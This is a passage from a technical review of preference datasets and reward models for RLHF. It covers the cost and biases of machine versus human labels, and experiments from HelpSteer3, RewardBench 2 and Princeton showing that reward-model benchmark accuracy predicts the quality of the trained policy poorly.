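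UltraFeedback also has weaknesses that more ratings would not fix. GPT-4 wrote some of the responses that it then rated, so any bias toward its own style would affect the labels. The prompts include the TruthfulQA questions, so a higher score on that test after training on the dataset is hard to interpret. A mistake in an automated process, such as UltraFeedback's scoring bug, can also corrupt many examples in the same way.

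Djuhera and colleagues found that a separate reward model agreed with the recorded choice in only 70 to 80% of pairs, for both UltraFeedback's machine ratings and HelpSteer's human ones. The reward model was trained on a mixture of preference datasets and may share their biases, so these similar rates don't prove that the two sets of ratings are equally accurate.

### Six hundred machine ratings for the price of one

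In *Balancing the Budget*, a preference label from GPT-4o cost 0.11 cents in February 2025. A human label, at 67 cents, cost about 600 times as much.

This would settle the question if errors were independent, but machine errors are not. If GPT-4o prefers confident answers, it will prefer them in all 600 pairs, and asking it three times about the same pair is not like asking three people. If errors were independent, a label from a person who is wrong 30% of the time would provide 0.16 units of information. For the same money, 600 labels from a machine that is right only 51% of the time would provide more, yet nobody would want a reward model trained on them.

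Human raters share biases too, but their disagreements can alert a developer to contested comparisons. The language-model judge in *Diverging Preferences* did not provide this signal, because it picked a winner about as often when people disagreed as when they agreed.

Most of the experiments on choosing pairs relied on machine labels. Pan and colleagues ranked responses with a reward model, Sun and colleagues used PairRM, and Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4's scores from UltraFeedback. Language models also judged the AlpacaEval answers. The results therefore show which data help a model score well with machine judges, and they may differ where people would disagree with those judges.

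Licences can also rule out machine ratings. In *HelpSteer2*, NVIDIA noted that the companies behind proprietary models such as GPT-4 restrict commercial use of preference data distilled from them, which was one of its reasons for paying people to rate responses.

### Sending only some pairs to people

In 2025, NVIDIA paid people to judge every pair in HelpSteer3-Preference, while Skywork used models to judge most of its data. Liu and colleagues report that Skywork had fewer than 20 annotators, who spent between 10 seconds and 5 minutes on each pair, at a cost of 10 to 70 cents per pair. At those prices, human checks of all 26 million pairs that Skywork kept would have cost between $2.6 million and $18 million.

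Liu and colleagues say that fewer than 500,000 pairs went through full human verification, which would cost at most $350,000. The true number of pairs was probably far lower, since they report that the team produced 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week. At that pace, half a million would have taken more than three years.

Dividing the work this way requires a rule for choosing which pairs people rate. An obvious rule is to send them the pairs on which several machine raters disagree, but people will disagree on some of those pairs too. Raters diverged on 39% of MultiPref pairs, and one more human opinion would not have settled most of them. Human judgement is worth more where a person can check something the machines got wrong, such as a fact or a program's output.

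People also need to check a random sample of the pairs on which all the machines agree, because a mistake that the machines share produces no disagreement and can't be found any other way.

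## Does a higher-scoring reward model give a better aligned model?

A higher-scoring reward model gives a better aligned model only up to a point. A reward model that scores very badly on accuracy tests also trains a bad policy, but among reasonably accurate ones, a higher score predicts little about how good the policy will be. This matters because much of the evidence on data quality, including NVIDIA's comparison of HelpSteer2 with older datasets, measures only the reward model's accuracy, whereas a developer usually wants a better policy.

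### Three reward models, three policies

In HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues aligned Llama 3.3 70B Instruct three times with leave-one-out REINFORCE, using a different reward model each time. One was trained on the English part of the dataset (general, STEM and code), another on the multilingual part, and the third, an older NVIDIA model, on HelpSteer2's ratings and preferences. They tested the resulting policies on MT Bench, Arena Hard and WildBench, which has 1,024 varied prompts from real users.

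| Reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Policy: Arena Hard | Policy: MT Bench | Policy: WildBench | Mean length on Arena Hard (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | – | 62.4 | 8.29 | 52.5 | 3,020 |
| Multilingual | 82.4 | 69.4 | 69.8 | 8.81 | 55.5 | 2,946 |
| English | 79.9 | 73.7 | 87.0 | 9.24 | 60.0 | 10,203 |
| Older NVIDIA model | 70.7 | 66.9 | 80.7 | 9.04 | 58.9 | 3,558 |

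The multilingual reward model scored highest on RM-Bench, but the policy trained with it came last of the three on every test. The older reward model scored almost 12 points lower on RM-Bench, yet its policy scored 11 points higher on Arena Hard. The Arena Hard confidence intervals are only about ±2 points, so the choice of prompts doesn't explain the reversal.

The English model did score highest on JudgeBench. The multilingual model beat the older one by only 2.5 points, or about nine of the 350 pairs, so that difference could be chance.

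The comparison has a serious flaw, because NVIDIA trained each policy on the prompts from its own reward model's dataset. The multilingual policy was trained on prompts in 13 languages other than English, but the tests were mostly in English. The English policy also trained for 430 steps of 64 prompts each, compared with 90 steps for the multilingual policy and 100 for the older reward model's policy. NVIDIA gave the English policy a lower learning rate because it had collapsed around step 140 at the rate used for the other two.

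More training could therefore explain why the English policy won, but not why the older model's policy beat the multilingual one, since those two runs had the same learning rate and nearly the same length. The language of the prompts might explain that second result. Also, with only three policies, a test unrelated to policy quality would still give the top score to the reward model that produced the best policy one time in three.

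### Why 8,000 pairs scored higher than 40,000

NVIDIA also trained reward models on separate parts of HelpSteer3-Preference. RM-Bench counts a comparison as easy if the correct response is longer or has more formatting than the wrong one, and as hard if the wrong response has that advantage. The pair counts below include near-ties and a 5% validation sample, which NVIDIA left out of training.

| Training data | Pairs | RM-Bench | Easy | Hard | JudgeBench |
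|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual | 8,063 | 82.4 | 86.5 | 80.0 | 69.4 |
| English (general, STEM and code) | 32,413 | 79.9 | 92.1 | 71.1 | 73.7 |
| Everything | 40,476 | 78.5 | 89.4 | 71.9 | 68.9 |
| STEM only | 4,918 | 78.4 | 90.6 | 70.1 | 68.9 |
| General only | 18,638 | 77.1 | 90.4 | 67.5 | 69.7 |
| Code only | 8,857 | 73.5 | 94.0 | 52.2 | 72.0 |

The multilingual part alone beat the full dataset on RM-Bench by almost four points. The STEM part, with an eighth of the pairs, matched the full dataset on both tests.

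The multilingual model was no better at spotting errors when style gave neither response an advantage. On those comparisons it scored 85.4 and the English model 85.7. The English model did better on the easy comparisons and much worse on the hard ones, because length and formatting swayed it more. The win rates show this in stages:

| The correct response is concise, and the wrong one is | English model prefers the correct one | Multilingual model prefers the correct one |
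|---|---|---|
| Concise | 84.6% | 84.7% |
| Long | 59.8% | 78.3% |
| Long, with headings, lists and bold text | 54.9% | 76.7% |

In the last row, the English model was close to guessing.

Length differences in the training data may explain this. Chosen responses were on average 3.6% longer than rejected ones in the multilingual part, 8.7% longer in the general part, 10.6% in STEM and 19.4% in code. The model trained only on code, where the difference was largest, scored highest on easy comparisons and lowest on hard ones.

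Code is another example of how good ratings can produce a low score. The code-only model scored 54.8 on JudgeBench's coding questions. NVIDIA asked its raters to consider comments and coding style as well as whether a program works, while JudgeBench and RM-Bench count only correctness. Those ratings may still be useful to a developer who wants readable code.

### The judge may like long answers too

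The English reward model's preference for longer responses lowered its score on RM-Bench but may have raised the Arena Hard score of the policy trained with it. The policy's answers on Arena Hard more than tripled in length, even though the chosen responses in the reward model's training data were at most 19% longer than the rejected ones. Another language model judges the Arena Hard answers and may also favour long ones, and Wang and colleagues report no length-corrected scores.

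Longer answers can't explain all of the gains. The older model's policy gained 18 points with answers only 18% longer than the starting model's, and the multilingual policy gained 7 points even though its answers became slightly shorter. Formatting could have contributed, since the older model's policy used about four times as many headings as the starting model and twice as much bold text.

Wang and colleagues defend the long answers with an example. When asked for a folk tune in ABC notation, a way of writing music as plain text, the English policy added an explanation of the notation, reasons for its choices, software recommendations and tips on composing. They argue that a beginner might welcome this and that skipping text is easier than asking again. But a longer answer has more room for mistakes. In this one, the final note is labelled a whole note, although the tune's settings make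 it a half note.

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) provides a fairer test because it uses a version of Arena Hard that statistically separates style from substance. NVIDIA trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with reward models of several sizes, and the largest, with 72 billion parameters, gave the best results. The 7-billion-parameter reward model raised scores mainly by making answers longer, while response lengths stayed much more stable with the largest. Even with the style correction, a higher RewardBench score did not necessarily lead to a higher Arena Hard score. The choice of reward model mattered less outside chat, changing competition mathematics scores by about 3% and code scores by less than 1%.

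### Seventeen reward models, one policy

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, reports a larger and better controlled comparison. Its benchmark has 1,865 prompts, most of them previously unused messages from real users. For most prompts, a reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25% instead of the 50% it would score with two responses.

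The RewardBench 2 paper first tested best-of-n sampling. A policy wrote 16 responses to each prompt from seven other benchmarks, and each of 113 reward models picked one response per prompt. The reward models' RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of their picks, so the benchmark is a good guide for this use.

They then used 17 reward models to train the same policy with PPO. The policy was Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model that had been through supervised fine-tuning only, and it averaged 54.1 over nine tests before PPO.

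| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Started from Tulu, trained on similar prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| The same, but made weak on purpose by flipping preferences in the training data | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Started from Tulu, trained on different prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
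| Started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The nine reward models in the first row differed by almost 19 points on RewardBench 2, but the policies trained with them differed by only 1.2 points. The lowest-scoring of the nine produced a slightly better policy (60.2) than the highest-scoring one (59.8). Accuracy did matter among reward models that scored lower than these nine, and training with the worst one left the policy much worse than it was before training.

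The three reward models with the highest benchmark scores were the best at picking responses but poor at training the policy. The top scorer, at 72.9, raised the policy's average by just 0.4 points. All three started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and did much worse at training the policy than reward models that started from Tulu, which is surprising because Tulu and Llama Instruct share a base model. Malik and colleagues repeated the runs with a weaker penalty for drift, and the gap remained. They also found that reward models slightly favour responses written by the model they started from, but did not show that this preference caused the poor results.

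Reward models also did somewhat worse when their training prompts differed from the policy's. This gives some support to NVIDIA's choice to train each policy on its own reward model's prompts, since one shared set might have favoured whichever reward model had seen similar prompts.

Malik and colleagues found the same pattern when they scored the 17 reward models on RM-Bench, the original RewardBench and a fourth benchmark, so it isn't peculiar to their own test. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had already reported a negative correlation between the best reward models' RewardBench scores and the results of training with them.

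*R-Align* (2026) compares two reward models that write critiques, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which performed about equally well on three benchmarks, one of them drawn from HelpSteer3. When each was used to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy, the reward rose steadily in both runs. On outside tests, however, the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the performance of the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. This single comparison doesn't show how often reward models with similar benchmark scores lead to such different results.

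### How an accurate reward model can teach slowly

Accuracy depends only on the order in which a reward model ranks responses. Reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart their scores are.

Suppose a policy writes four responses to a prompt, and one reward model scores them, from worst to best, 0.70, 0.71, 0.72 and 0.73. It orders all six pairs correctly, but in RLOO, where a response's advantage is its score minus the mean score of the others, the best response has an advantage of only 0.73 − 0.71 = 0.02. A second reward model scores the same responses 0.2, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9. It orders one pair incorrectly, but the best response's advantage is 0.9 − 0.37 = 0.53, so training pushes the policy towards that response about 27 times as strongly. The two reward models may still have the same overall range of scores if the first uses most of its range on bad responses that this policy never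 writes.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, call the spread of scores over a policy's own responses the reward variance. They prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to

(reward variance)^(−1/3)

so this minimum doubles when the variance falls to an eighth. GRPO should suffer less from closely spaced scores than RLOO, because it divides by their standard deviation, but that also magnifies any noise in them.

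To test the theory, the team used ArmoRM as a stand-in for human preferences and trained five reward models on its judgements. They varied how many of the training pairs came from the policy itself, a 2.8-billion-parameter model, rather than other models. They made a sixth reward model by moving ArmoRM's scores closer together without changing their order. They put all rewards on the same scale.

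| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other models' responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Squeezed ArmoRM | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed version was perfectly accurate, but the policy improved much more slowly with it than with less accurate reward models. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on a learned reward model beat training on ArmoRM's own scores. With longer training, true quality levelled off sooner with the learned models than with ArmoRM's scores, and could fall.

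After one pass, the gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses and −0.51 with accuracy on other models' responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. The negative correlations don't mean that accuracy does harm. All these correlations come from six reward models, and the artificial one strongly affects them. Variance and accuracy on the policy's responses rank the five trained models in the same order, so the experiment can't separate their effects without the artificial one.

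The last column matters because benchmarks use responses from other models. The reward model trained on none of the policy's responses was the best of the five in that column, but the worst on the policy's own responses, which are the ones it would have to score. This problem grows during training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that the policy moves towards responses that were rare or absent in the preference data, and that accuracy on the old pairs does not guarantee accuracy on those responses.

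In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues trained several small policies with four public reward models, whose RewardBench scores ranged from 65.4 to 90.9. Which reward model worked best depended on the policy. The one that scored 65.4 had the highest reward variance for every policy, and training with it produced the largest increase in the reward it assigned, but it was too inaccurate for true quality to rise as well. A reward model therefore needs both accuracy and high reward variance.

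### Mistakes that help

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, a later paper from the same Princeton group, argue that counting mistakes is misleading because some of them do no harm. In the simplest case they analyse, the push that training gives to a response y is

π(y) × (r(y) − average reward)

where π(y) is the probability that the policy writes it and r(y) is its reward. A common response with a fairly good reward can therefore get a stronger push than a rare excellent one.

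Suppose a policy writes an excellent response 1% of the time, a mediocre one 50% of the time and a bad one the other 49% of the time, with true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. Its average true reward is 0.26.

- With correct rewards, the push is 0.01 × 0.74 = 0.007 for the excellent response and 0.5 × 0.24 = 0.12 for the mediocre one.
- If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response 0, the average falls to 0.01. The pushes become 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.01 and 0.5 × (−0.01) = −0.005.

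With correct rewards, the policy first moves mostly towards the mediocre response, and Shang and colleagues prove that it can stay stuck there arbitrarily long. The mistaken reward prevents this. Other mistakes, such as a wrong score for a response that the policy almost never generates, have little effect.

This analysis led to versions of accuracy that weight mistakes by how much harm they do. For Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, these measures usually predicted the trained policy's performance better than plain accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak. Developers therefore have no low-compute test that reliably replaces training a policy and evaluating it.

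### What else a RewardBench score measures

The way some RewardBench pairs were built can inflate a reward model's score. According to Wang and colleagues, the chosen responses to its mathematics problems put the final answer in a box, while the rejected ones put it after the heading "# Answer". A reward model can learn to prefer the box without checking the mathematics. In some Chat-Hard pairs, GPT-4 decided which response was better, which favours reward models trained on GPT-4's judgements.

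The top scores on RewardBench also exceed 95%, which leaves little room for improvement. The leading models on it score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2, partly because the questions are harder and random guessing earns a lower score. But scores on the two benchmarks also agreed less closely for other groups' reward models than for those Malik and colleagues trained, which may mean that those groups had tuned their models to RewardBench.

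NVIDIA replaced RewardBench with RM-Bench, which avoids some of these clues by taking its chat responses from a single model and inserting errors into some of them. RM-Bench was not a better predictor in NVIDIA's own comparison of three policies, and its scores are also nearing the maximum, with the best Skywork model already at 96.0.

### Which earlier results become less certain

Small differences in RewardBench scores, such as the one-point lead of NVIDIA's combined reward model over plain regression, give little reason to expect a better policy, even if they are not due to chance.

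A large difference in reward model scores may make little difference to the policies trained with them. On the original RewardBench, the nine good reward models in Malik and colleagues' experiment scored between 76.2 and 85.9 and trained almost equally good policies, while one that scored 67.9 trained a worse one. NVIDIA's reward model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 88.8, compared with 79.1 for the one trained on Open Assistant and 66.1 for the one trained on the original HelpSteer. If the same pattern held for NVIDIA's much larger models, HelpSteer2 would train a better policy than HelpSteer but perhaps no better a policy than Open Assistant. Nobody has tested this, and an average over nine benchmarks might not reflect a gain in ordinary conversation.

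Skywork's gains from data curation were also measured on reward-model benchmarks, so a developer can't assume that its reward model will train a different family of policies well. Malik and colleagues recommend reusing the recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of the model itself. In practice, this means training a new reward model on the same data, starting from a model close to the policy. If they are right, an open preference dataset is more useful to other developers than the reward model trained on it.

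Results from best-of-n sampling are more reliable, including SMORM's advantage and the curve that Aouad and colleagues fitted to the amount of data. In best-of-n sampling, the reward model only has to rank finished responses, so its accuracy directly affects which response is chosen. These results still don't show what would happen if a policy were trained against the same reward models.

The DPO experiments avoid this problem because they evaluate the policy itself, but their results depend on language-model judges, as does REINFORCE's large lead on Arena Hard. A blind human ranking of the English policy's 10,000-character answers against the older model's 3,600-character ones, like the ranking NVIDIA ran for the original HelpSteer, would show whether people agree with Arena Hard's judge.
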